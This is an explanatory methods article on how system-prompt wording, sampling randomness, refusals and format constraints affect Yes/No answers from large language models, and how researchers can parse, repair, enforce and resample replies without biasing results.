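# Prompt sensitivity of large language models: how system-prompt wording and instruction-following failures change outputs

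## System prompts, sampling and closed questions

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Prompt sensitivity is change in the model's answers when somebody alters the prompt in a way that should not matter, such as listing the same two options in the opposite order. This is a practical problem when people treat the replies as data. Suppose a researcher asks one of OpenAI's GPT models whether cities should ban private cars from their centres, adds the instruction "respond only Yes or No", and sends the same text a hundred times. Most replies may well be one word, but some will be "Yes" and others "No". Other replies are short essays on congestion and disabled access, or lists of considerations without choosing an answer, and a few decline to take a position.

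The car question is a closed question, meaning that its permitted answers appear in the prompt. How the researcher should handle the stray replies depends on their cause, and identifying the cause requires some understanding of how a model produces a reply.

### How a model produces a reply

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a model as a continuous function that returns the log probability of the next token. Any edit to the prompt changes the function's input, so even an edit that a human reader would overlook can shift the probabilities.

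The software then usually picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose the first token of the reply to the car question has these invented probabilities: 0.60 for "Yes", 0.20 for "No", 0.15 for "Whether" and 0.05 for "I". A reply that starts with "Whether" will probably become an essay, because every later token depends on the ones before it, so the random choice of the first token can determine the form of the whole reply.

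A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 the invented probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 "Yes" rises to about 0.85 and "Whether" falls to about 0.05. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, and the researcher would collect a hundred identical replies of "Yes", even though other tokens had 40% of the probability at T = 1. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, Lin (2027) writes that temperature 0 gives near-perfect consistency between repetitions but may also be the setting least representative of how people ordinarily use the model.

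Developers can largely no longer choose the temperature on the leading models, which are reasoning models that generate working before the visible reply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and the option that returns token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra does not allow reasoning to be turned off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature. For the preceding version, Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5.1* page says temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Researchers working with these models therefore cannot switch off the randomness or read the probability of "Yes" directly, and must estimate it from repeated draws. Some smaller GPT-6 models, such as GPT-6 Luna, still run without reasoning.

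Reasoning also makes it unreliable to force a one-word answer by capping the reply at a few tokens. The reasoning counts toward the cap, and Anthropic warns that a small limit can end the reply before any visible text appears.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a large body of text (pretraining). Anthropic notes that a model at this stage is poor at following instructions. Further training on instructions paired with fitting replies, known as instruction tuning, makes the model more likely to obey a prompt such as "respond only Yes or No". So does reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative replies and training favours the kind they ranked higher. Both methods change probabilities rather than install a rule that the software enforces, so some probability usually remains on other words, such as "Whether".

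### Where the instruction sits, and which door it goes through

A researcher can put "respond only Yes or No" next to the question or in the system prompt. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, describe the system prompt as the layer of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user turn. The user message contains the current request. If the two conflict, the system prompt is supposed to take precedence. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, give the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi. The model should refuse the user's request.

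The terms for these roles vary. OpenAI (2024) renamed the application builder's role from "system" to "developer" and kept a separate "platform" role for messages that OpenAI adds. Its current documentation compares the developer message to a function definition in a programming language and the user message to the function's arguments, and gives the developer message priority.

Who writes the system prompt depends on how a person reaches the model. An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send a request to the model and receive the reply, and the sender supplies the standing instructions or leaves them out. Chat products such as ChatGPT and the Claude apps come with the company's own. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps place one at the start of every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to the API. These texts are long. Patsakis and colleagues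 compared five that Anthropic had published, averaging 3,080 words, with leaked counterparts averaging 20,215, most of the extra being instructions for tools. (Nobody outside the company can verify the leaked versions.)

So the same model name can refer to two systems that behave rather differently. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), all seven systems had lower average accuracy over nine benchmarks through the chat interface than through the API. The two rankings of the systems correlated at only 0.52, so a model's API ranking is a weak guide to its ranking among chat products.

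Differences in behaviour between the API and chat products are harder to predict. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a safety audit, found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice the intensity of harmful behaviours through the API as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. On psychological questionnaires, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) recorded lower hostility through the API across seven models. A pilot for *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), a psychology experiment on GPT-4o, had to abandon the API because the model frequently refused a task there that it carried out in the web interface, and the experimenters never learned why. Chat products can differ from the API in tools and settings as well as in system prompt, so these comparisons do not show that the system prompt alone caused the differences. They do show that a result from one route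 needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

### Sampling noise, instruction-following failure and prompt sensitivity

For the earlier car question, the researcher sends the original prompt in two batches of a hundred, then tries a version that ends "respond only No or Yes". The counts below are invented.

| Prompt, 100 replies each | Yes | No | Neither | Yes as a share of Yes and No |
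|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, first batch | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| Original wording, second batch | 55 | 26 | 19 | 68% |
| Options in reverse order | 34 | 47 | 19 | 42% |

The fall from 75% to 68% is sampling noise, which is the variation between replies to an identical prompt that occurs because each token is randomly chosen from the possible next tokens. With about eighty one-word replies in each batch, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 7-point gap is ordinary.

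The "Neither" column holds instruction-following failures, which are replies that break an explicit instruction in the prompt, whatever their content. A thoughtful essay on urban transport therefore counts as a failure, and a bare "No" counts as a success even if it is a foolish answer.

Reversing the order of the options lowered the share to 42%, from 71% across the two original batches combined. The 29-point gap is about four and a half standard errors, too large to attribute to random sampling. This is prompt sensitivity, because the order of the options shouldn't affect the answer to whether cities should ban cars.

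The effects of wording and sampling are easy to confuse when there are few replies. Suppose the wording made no difference and the true share of Yes were 75%. With one usable answer for each of two versions, the answers would still differ 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against single samples for this reason, based on measurements from idea generation. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated sampling from the same model for 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Creative tasks differ from yes/no questions, but these figures show that the relative size of the two effects can depend on what is measured, even within one experiment.

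Failures to follow instructions can also look like sensitivity to wording. If a new wording turned fifteen of the twenty "No" replies in the first batch into essays and left the sixty "Yes" replies alone, the share of Yes among the Yes/No replies would rise from 75% to 92%, even though no reply had switched from No to Yes.

In psychology, test–retest reliability is agreement between repetitions of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions meant to be equivalent. Lin applies the first to repeated prompts and the second to reworded ones. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction with two standard deviations for each model and question, one over ten repeats of a fixed prompt and the other over thirty wordings at temperature 0, where sampling should contribute little. If a reasoning model rejects the temperature setting,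 researchers have to draw several replies per wording and separate the effects of wording and sampling statistically. The main analysis in *Brittlebench* (2026), a robustness benchmark, has no separate term for run-to-run variation, so its figure for prompt sensitivity is only an upper bound.

There is some disagreement over which prompt changes "should not matter". *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires wording variants to keep the task, the inserted material and the answer format constant. Lin also counts prompts with different option labels and response formats as equivalent. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg (2025) in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. Lin's view treats this as a failure of reliability, while under the stricter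 definition the relabelled question is arguably a different instrument. Lin's view seems better for reporting what a model "prefers", because a choice that depends on the option's label is hardly a preference. Oh and Demberg also altered the models' judgments by recasting "Respond with one word only." as a polite question, a change that should not matter under either definition.

### Refusals and usable replies

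A refusal is a reply that declines to answer the question. Under the instruction "respond only Yes or No", it is an instruction-following failure, but it should be counted separately from failures such as essays, which may still contain an answer. The model writes some refusals itself, while others come from a separate safety filter. Anthropic documents a filter refusal that arrives as a successful response with empty content and the word "refusal" in a status field. A script that checks only for error codes will record it as a blank. A model that refuses every time can also look stable because its replies show no variation. For that reason, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* marks variation as undefined, rather than zero, when there are fewer than two valid answers.

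A usable reply is one that a rule, fixed in advance, can assign to one of the permitted answers. The usable rate is the share of all replies drawn that are usable. Rules differ a good deal in strictness:

- *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), a questionnaire study, accepted a reply only if it held the expected number of integers, all between 1 and 7.
- *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) accepted a number that the model repeated within a sentence, and recorded a reply with two different numbers as null.
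- *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) asked for "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" alone, and took the first of those words to appear anywhere in the reply.

The last rule recovers an answer from many replies, but for the car question it would wrongly count "I can't give a Yes or No to that" as Yes.

A reply can break the instruction and still be usable. "Yes, because the air would be cleaner" disobeys "respond only Yes or No", but the answer is clear. If eight of the essays in the first invented batch end in a plain verdict, the usable rate for the same hundred replies is 80% under a strict rule and 88% under a lenient one. This is why the rule must be fixed beforehand. Lin lists the free choice of parsing rules among the ways researchers can search, knowingly or not, for a significant result.

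### Who depends on closed answers

Survey and psychology researchers are the most obvious users of closed questions. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) had models answer items from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies in the role of invented respondents, a hundred questions each. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' answers with human legal judgments, using a system prompt that asked for only a quantity. The researchers put each question to each of twenty-six models twenty times and recorded a reply as missing when they could not easily extract a number. Such gaps are common enough to plan for. In a word-association task in *From Associations to Activations* (2026), first-attempt compliance ranged from 62.3% to 96.9% across eight models.

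Safety evaluators also need replies they can count. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) counts how often a model gives in during bargaining, and an incorrectly formatted reply cannot be counted as either giving in or not. Even after repeated attempts, one condition yielded valid replies for only 98 of 101 scenarios.

Much evaluation now relies on model graders, which are models that score other models' output, usually by choosing from a short list of verdicts. The grading instruction is itself a prompt and has the same weaknesses. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether features of fifty grading prompts, such as length, syntax or the layout of the criteria, correlated with agreement between graders. None did beyond chance, so the results offer no simple stylistic rule for writing grading prompts.

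Software that acts on a model's reply can fail when the reply's wording varies. For example, a program that sends a customer's message to the refunds desk only if the reply is exactly "Yes" would miss "Yes, this looks like a refund request". OpenAI also warns developers not to assume that the text is in the first item of the response. Its Structured Outputs feature holds the reply to a format the developer specifies. A format that permits only two values can prevent long answers, but how often the model gives each value still depends on sampling and the prompt's wording.

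## What comes back when a model is told to answer only Yes or No

Replies that break the instruction "respond only Yes or No" fall into roughly five kinds. Researchers in many fields mention them in their methods sections, often briefly. The examples below are invented replies to the earlier car question.

| Kind of failure | Example | Can a reader recover Yes or No? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted answer with extra words | "Yes, because the air would be cleaner." | Yes |
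| Hedge | "There are good arguments on both sides." | No |
| Third answer | "Only on weekdays." | No, though the view is clear |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not take a position on this." | No |
| Empty or cut-off reply | "Cities differ in how much they" | No |

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* had four models judge political debates and answer only "Pro", "Con" or "Tie". Most of the faulty replies added a stray space or full stop, or put the verdict in a sentence. In others, the model gave no verdict and said it could not determine the person's position without more information, which could count as a hedge or a refusal.

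A model can refuse to answer and still follow the instruction, because some survey questions offer "Refused" as an option. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) counted both that choice and refusals in the model's own words as refusals. On opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, the smallest Llama 2 chat model refused up to 51.4% of the time and the largest less than 10%.

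Empty replies can be the hardest to interpret. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models play survey respondents and tick every option that applied. On a question about political activity on social media, GPT-4o mini returned an empty list for 131 of 324 respondents, although "None of the above" was an option. The software accepted all 131 as valid. Doudkin compared two ways of asking, and the gap in error between them was 4.70 percentage points when the lists were left empty, 1.57 when they were read as "None of the above", and 13.38 when they were excluded. Doudkin kept the question out of the headline results because the gap depended on how the empty lists were treated.

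Cut-off replies are easier to fix because the researcher sets the length limit. Doudkin raised the limit for one model from 400 to 2,000 tokens after finding truncated replies.

### Measured rates

The 2024 debate study tested models that are now outdated, but it reported the form of the replies separately from whether they contained an answer. Its prompt required one of the three labels, even if the model was uncertain, with no other words or punctuation. The ranges cover three questions about the debates.

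| Model | Replies in exactly the required form | Replies from which a text search extracted an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.7–99.9% | 99.8–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.1–99.8% | 99.8–100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00–0.04% | 95.1–97.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.2–67.1% | 81.5–100% |

Llama 2 almost never replied with only Yes or No, but nearly all its replies contained one of the labels. A strict rule would therefore have discarded almost all of them, while the lenient rule discarded less than 5%. Mistral's lowest compliance rate was 17.2%, when the prompt contained both a whole debate and a description of a voter. The rate was 67.1% when the prompt contained only the description, so compliance depends on the prompt as well as the model.

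*From Associations to Activations*, the word-association study from February 2026, shows how much retries can help. Eight open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were given a list of sixteen words and had to pick the two most related to a cue. A reply passed if it held exactly two words, both from the list. On average, 85.3% of first replies passed, ranging from 62.3% for Rnj-1 to 96.9% for Phi-4. After a failed reply, the model received a repair prompt that restated the rules and flagged the previous answer as invalid, and then had up to five more tries. Seven of the eight models ended with pass rates between 96.3% and 99.0%.

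The eighth, Mistral 7B, rose only from 81.8% to 86.8%. Rnj-1 started well below it and finished at 99.0%, the highest of all. The repairs fixed about 97% of Rnj-1's initial failures and 27% of Mistral's, so a low first-pass rate is a poor predictor of whether repair will work.

Doudkin's September 2026 study included newer commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. After at most two repeat requests, 19,410 of 19,510 replies (99.5%) were valid. Of the 100 invalid replies, 94 came from Gemini 3.7 Flash when it had to give a percentage for each of sixteen options in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The model gave 500 replies in this task, so 18.8% were still malformed after three attempts, compared with 0.5% invalid replies overall. When the same model had to choose options from the same list, all 500 replies were valid. Restricting both methods to the 406 respondents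 with valid replies changed the measured difference only slightly, from 4.70 points to 4.47.

None of the three studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and only the debate study asked for a bare one-word answer. Anyone planning to rely on Yes/No replies needs a pilot run that counts each kind of failure separately for each model and question. Even if a pilot of a hundred replies shows no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

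### Matching the text

The cheapest way to turn replies into data is a program that searches them for the permitted words. The trouble starts with replies such as "No, I would say yes". A person reads this as Yes, since the opening "No" only dismisses something the question implied. A program that takes the first match records No. Taking the last match instead fixes this reply and breaks others:

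| Reply | Person's reading | First match | Last match | Ends in "yes", otherwise No | Whole reply must be "Yes" or "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "No, I would say yes." | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unusable |
| "Yes, although drivers will say no." | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unusable |
| "I have no opinion on this." | Refusal | No | No | No | Unusable |

(The last column's rule ignores a final full stop. A program that looks for letters instead of whole words does worse still, because "know" and "not" both contain "no".)

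The fifth column is a rule from code that a user posted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Alter prompt to get expected answers*. The program put three Yes/No questions about a document to GPT-4. It recorded Yes if the reply ended in "Yes" or "yes" and No otherwise, so a refusal, an empty reply or "Yes." with a full stop would all have become No. The program also pasted all three questions into every request, so each reply held three answers, and the code checked only the last. It recorded No, No, Yes, as the user expected, but all three were answers to the third question, and that answer changed between calls even at temperature 0.

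Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies to opinion questions by hand and found that string matching agreed with the labels only 55% of the time. Those replies came from wordy models of 2023 and early 2024. String matching would have far less room for error with a newer model that nearly always answers in one word.

Matching errors are worse when their rate differs between the conditions a study compares than when it is uniform. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested in *The Format Tax* whether output formats reduce accuracy. On mathematics problems, their matching program kept missing correct answers wrapped in formatting marks, which made the formats look more harmful than they were. They replaced the program with a model that judged whether two answers were equivalent.

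The strict rule in the last column leaves some replies unclassified but rarely misclassifies one. A reasonable procedure is to apply it first and send only the unclassified replies to a person or a second model.

### Asking again

A repair prompt tells the model that its reply was invalid and asks for another. At temperature 0, resending the original prompt usually produces the same reply, so the word-association study changed the prompt first and switched to random sampling only for the later tries.

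The main objection to the method is this same change of prompt. A repaired answer to the car question responds to a conversation in which the model has already hedged and been corrected, so it answers a different question from the other replies. It's quite possible that the correction pushes the model toward one side. Comparing the share of Yes among first-time and repaired answers is worth doing but can't settle whether this happens, because the replies that needed repair came from occasions when the model was inclined to hedge. At the least, the data should mark which answers are repairs.

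A gentler version changes only the format of a reply and keeps its answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Haiku to reformat unreadable replies from two models, and scores improved in two of the formats. This suits replies that contain an answer in the wrong format, but not refusals, which contain no answer to reformat.

### Enforcing the format

Constrained decoding, the method behind enforced structured output, can also make invalid replies impossible. At each step, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In the earlier invented example, "Yes" and "No" had first-token probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20. The program divides both by their sum, 0.80, so the model answers "Yes" 75% of the time and "No" 25%. Discarding all replies except "Yes" and "No" would give the same split on average, with the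 same potential for bias.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version. Write Z₁, Z₂ and so on for the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step of an answer. Then

P(answer with the constraint) = P(answer without it) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the constraint can never make the correct answer less likely. The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that the prompt, the required format and any preceding reasoning stay the same.

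This is reassuring for a test with right answers, where an unusable reply scores zero anyway, but much less so for a question of opinion. The formula makes every permitted answer more likely, including wrong ones, and doesn't show what the model would have concluded if it had written an essay instead.

Options longer than one token also distort the results, because the program checks only whether the next token is allowed. Suppose the permitted answers are "Strongly agree" and "Disagree", and the model gives probability 0.30 to each of the first tokens "Strongly" and "Disagree". Without the constraint, it would follow "Strongly" with "agree" only a tenth of the time, and would otherwise write something like "Strongly held views exist on both sides". The complete answers then have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.30. Under the constraint, "agree" is the only token allowed after "Strongly", so the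 two answers become equally likely. "Yes" and "No" avoid this problem because each is normally a single token.

Researchers have disputed since 2024 whether enforced formats make models reason worse. Tam and colleagues compared free answers with several levels of restriction on models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and found that stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Part of the cause was the order of the output. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so it did no reasoning before answering. Unreadable replies, rather than worse reasoning, may explain some of the other losses. On school mathematics problems, the program could not read 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies. On classification tasks, which are more like closed questions, JSON mode did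 about as well as free text and sometimes better.

Lee and colleagues gave ten models the same problems under three conditions: with no format, with a format requested in the prompt, and with the format both requested and enforced. In the six open models, most of the loss in performance came from the request. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it when the format was only requested. The request lowered performance by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. On four-option science questions, only 7 of 48 comparisons were significant.

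Three of the four commercial models in that study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing JSON didn't systematically hurt their accuracy either, though GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points under enforced XML. The open models recovered most of their lost accuracy when they reasoned freely before formatting the answer, as current reasoning models do by default.

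Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026) reached a compatible conclusion in tests of eleven open models. With the same prompt and expected format, the models were at least as accurate with enforcement as without it, and ruling out invalid answers gave the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%. Very small models may be an exception. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that below about 3 billion parameters, producing the structure can compete with solving the problem, so the model may give a wrong answer in valid form. The evidence therefore gives little reason to fear that enforcement itself damages reasoning when a large current model is asked a Yes/No question.

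Besides affecting accuracy, a format can change how a model portrays a population. Doudkin's simulated respondents differed depending on whether the model had to choose options or give each a percentage. When choosing, two of five models produced a panel of 500 Americans in which no one had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents. Software could easily read both formats, and a validity check would have passed either.

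*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods on opinions. Ten open models played respondents in four American and German surveys, producing 32 million simulated answers through eight methods. Their answers generally matched individual people's best when the models were restricted to valid options. In the three surveys about voting, this scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than reading the first token's probabilities. The fourth survey showed no significant difference. The models were scored on matching particular people's answers, so the results don't directly show which method best captures a model's own view.

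For the car question, the main drawback of enforcement is that the model can no longer hedge or refuse. If it would have refused half the time, the data will still contain a hundred clean answers and no sign of trouble. Adding "Cannot answer" to the permitted values allows for those replies, but it turns the question into one with three options. Running a small sample without enforcement can also reveal what the constraint is suppressing.

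### Reading the token probabilities

If the provider reveals token probabilities, one request can in principle replace a hundred repeats of the same request. The researcher asks for the most probable first tokens, adds up the probabilities for the variants of each answer ("Yes", "yes"), and rescales the totals. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that these figures may closely approximate how often each answer would appear if the request were repeated. It also warns that the first token may belong to a preliminary comment instead of the answer.

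Providers often return probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens, and a permitted answer can be missing from them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes one method for filling the gap, which divides the probability not covered by the twenty tokens equally among the missing options and caps each share at the lowest probability among the options that did appear. Suppose "Yes" has 0.60, "No" is missing, and the twenty tokens together account for 0.97. "No" then receives 0.03, and after rescaling "Yes" has 95%. If no permitted answer appears in the list, the method assigns equal probability to all of them. A model that puts all its probability on "I" as the first word of a refusal would therefore be recorded as 50% Yes and 50% No.

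Wang and colleagues tested the more basic assumption that the first token predicts the written answer. For six open models, they compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option chosen in the full reply. On the opinion questions, the two differed in as many as 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the gap, but a considerable part remained without them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, first tokens understated the small model's accuracy, giving 34.9% compared with 41.0% for its written answers.

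The prompt also influenced first tokens more than written answers. When it included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt. In that study, the two methods were about equally robust for a version of Mistral, the only model where they agreed.

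These are old models, and the first token is more informative when a model reliably opens with the answer, but later results are still discouraging. Ahnert and colleagues asked each question with the options written out or lettered, and in normal or reversed order. They then measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with restricted choice. They advise against using token probabilities for simulated surveys.

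Reasoning models add an obstacle even when token probabilities are available, as they are for open models. The answer's probability has to come from the first token after the reasoning, and the reasoning may have already determined the answer. A model might conclude Yes in six runs out of ten and No in four, with the final token close to certain every time. A single request would show near-certainty, and estimating the 60% chance of Yes would take repeated runs, which removes the method's advantage of needing only one request.

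Asking the model to write down its probabilities measures something different, although the output looks similar. Ahnert and colleagues found that this worked well for matching the spread of opinion within groups of people. But a stated 70% for Yes does not mean that 70 of 100 replies would be Yes, since the model can give that figure and still answer Yes every time. The percentages may also add up to more than the question allows. On a German survey item that allowed at most two answers, and so a total of at most 200%, two of the models Doudkin tested averaged totals of 620% and 760%, compared with 192% for the real respondents.

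### Letting a second model classify free text

The remaining approach does not require a one-word answer. The model answers freely, and in a second request the same model or another one classifies the reply as Yes, No or neither. This keeps hedges and refusals visible and preserves the full text in case someone questions the classification. In Ahnert and colleagues' comparison, this was the most stable method for the larger models, with agreement of 0.76, barely higher than restricted choice, but it needed orders of magnitude more computing time.

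A classifier's accuracy needs to be tested. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B sorted only 35% of replies correctly in tests by Wang and colleagues, compared with 55% for string matching. Adding four examples raised its accuracy to 72%. Further training raised it to 96% with 80 hand-labelled replies and to 99% with 1,000. Today's large models should need much less help, but the experiment shows that using a model to read the replies doesn't guarantee accuracy. Labelling about a hundred replies by hand is enough to detect a classifier as inaccurate as Mistral 7B was without examples.

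The list of categories matters as much as the classifier. Ahnert and colleagues limited their second step to the survey's own options, which makes sense when the aim is to predict a respondent's choice. If the same design were used for the car question, with only Yes and No available, the classifier would have to label "There are good arguments on both sides" as one or the other, and its guess would be recorded as the first model's opinion. The categories should therefore include one for each kind of failure the researcher wants to count.

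## Drawing extra replies to make up for unusable ones

Some replies will contain no answer, however carefully a researcher sorts them. The simplest remedy is over-sampling, or drawing more replies than the analysis needs so that enough usable ones remain. Every extra reply comes from the original prompt, so over-sampling avoids the main objection to repair prompts. However, the usable replies may not be representative of all the replies.

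### How many replies to draw

If an analysis requires m usable replies and a fraction u of replies are usable, collecting them takes m/u draws on average. The researcher estimates u from a pilot run. For example, if 31% of the pilot replies to the car question were usable, collecting 100 usable replies should take 100/0.31 draws, or about 323.

Sending exactly 323 requests would leave the researcher short nearly half the time. The number of draws needed varies around its average with a standard deviation of √(m(1 − u))/u, which is about 27 here. Adding 1.645 standard deviations gives roughly a 95% chance of having enough:

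n ≈ m/u + 1.645 × √(m(1 − u))/u

For these values the formula gives 367. The exact answer is slightly higher, so 370 is a sensible round number.

The pilot is a bigger source of uncertainty. If 31 of 100 pilot replies were usable, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 41%. At 23%, 370 draws would yield only about 85 usable replies. So before seeing any answers, the researcher should write down a rule for what to do after the first batch.

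A researcher can either send a fixed number of requests and analyse the usable replies, or continue until m usable replies have arrived. Both rules are safe because the decision to stop depends on the number of requests or usable replies, not on the answers. Checking the share of Yes answers after each batch and stopping once it looks convincing will bias the result. If the requests run in parallel, the researcher should count replies in the order the requests were sent, because the first m to arrive will tend to be the quick ones.

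The rule also needs an upper limit on extra draws, because some questions never produce a usable reply. In the abandoned API pilot for *Kernels of Selfhood*, GPT-4o refused some questions every time.

### Stopping rules in use

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* used separate resampling rules for badly formatted replies and refusals. The software resampled a badly formatted reply up to ten times, which left one condition with valid replies for 98 of 101 scenarios. To estimate how often a model gave in to a threat, the researchers wanted twenty completed replies per scenario. They resampled up to twenty times for each reply if the model refused, so a scenario could take as many as 400 draws. They excluded any scenario that still had fewer than twenty completed replies.

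If u is the usable rate, the probability of getting no usable reply in k tries is (1 − u)^k. For ten tries, that is about 2% when the usable rate is 31% and about 60% when it is 5%. A retry limit therefore removes mostly the items with the lowest usable rates, and an average over the remaining items describes an easier set than the one the researcher designed.

Instead of retrying, a study can set a minimum share of valid replies. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 play 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and answer 22 questions from an upcoming local survey. Each simulated resident answered once. A question stayed in the analysis if at least 10% of its simulated replies were valid, and all 22 questions passed. This threshold is very low, because a question that just met it would have had about 127 answers, enough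 for a fairly small sampling error, but no valid answer from nine-tenths of the simulated residents.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, were much stricter. They repeated four experiments on political opinion with ten models, and dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its replies were missing in any condition. Only three models supplied enough replies for all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not supply enough for any. A strict threshold prevents averages based on a handful of replies, but it also selects the models most likely to answer. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its results on the 2024 US presidential election. Its plots omit models that did not give percentages in a readable form, and the remaining ones may be unusually likely to make confident forecasts.

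Thresholds for valid answers can also turn a low failure rate into a large loss of data. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model completed a personality questionnaire fifteen times and refused 37 of the 1,500 items, or 2.5%. The researchers kept a questionnaire only if it had valid answers to at least 14 of the 16 items for every trait. Only ten of the fifteen qualified, so they lost a third of the sample.

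### Why extra draws do not remove bias

Suppose that every reply to the car question leans one way, including the essays and refusals, in the sense that the model would have come down on that side if it had given a verdict. Let q be the share leaning Yes. Replies that lean Yes are usable at a rate uY, and replies that lean No at a rate uN. The share of Yes among the usable replies is then

observed share of Yes = q·uY / (q·uY + (1 − q)·uN)

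Usable replies can misrepresent the split when half of all replies lean Yes (q = 0.5) and half lean No. If 90% of the Yes-leaning replies are usable but only 45% of the No-leaning ones are, the observed share of Yes replies is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.225), or 67%, rather than 50%.

Drawing more replies does not correct this bias. About 148 draws would yield 100 usable replies, and about 14,800 would yield 10,000, but both samples would centre on 67% when the correct answer is 50%. The margin of error would shrink from about 9 percentage points to about 1, so the larger sample would appear to rule out the correct answer.

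The formula is simpler in odds. The observed odds of Yes against No equal the true odds multiplied by uY/uN. If both rates are 30%, the researcher loses 70% of the replies but the result is unbiased, so a low usable rate doesn't prove bias. The odds also show how large a difference in usable rates it would take to produce a result from an even split. An observed Yes share of 67% is odds of two to one, so replies leaning Yes would have to be twice as likely to be usable. For a share of 95%, or nineteen to one, they would have to be nineteen times as likely.

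Researchers can't directly observe what opinion a model would have given if it hadn't refused, but they can check whether failures are more common in some conditions than in others, and they often are. In Pate and colleagues' experiment on oil drilling and immigration, the rate of missing replies differed significantly between control and treatment prompts for six of the ten models. Any difference in average opinion between those conditions would partly reflect which replies were missing. Pate and colleagues suspect that an internal mechanism prevents the models from answering. Short token limits may have contributed, since early tests with a limit of 1,000 tokens gave low response rates for reasoning models, and the final limit was only 2,000.

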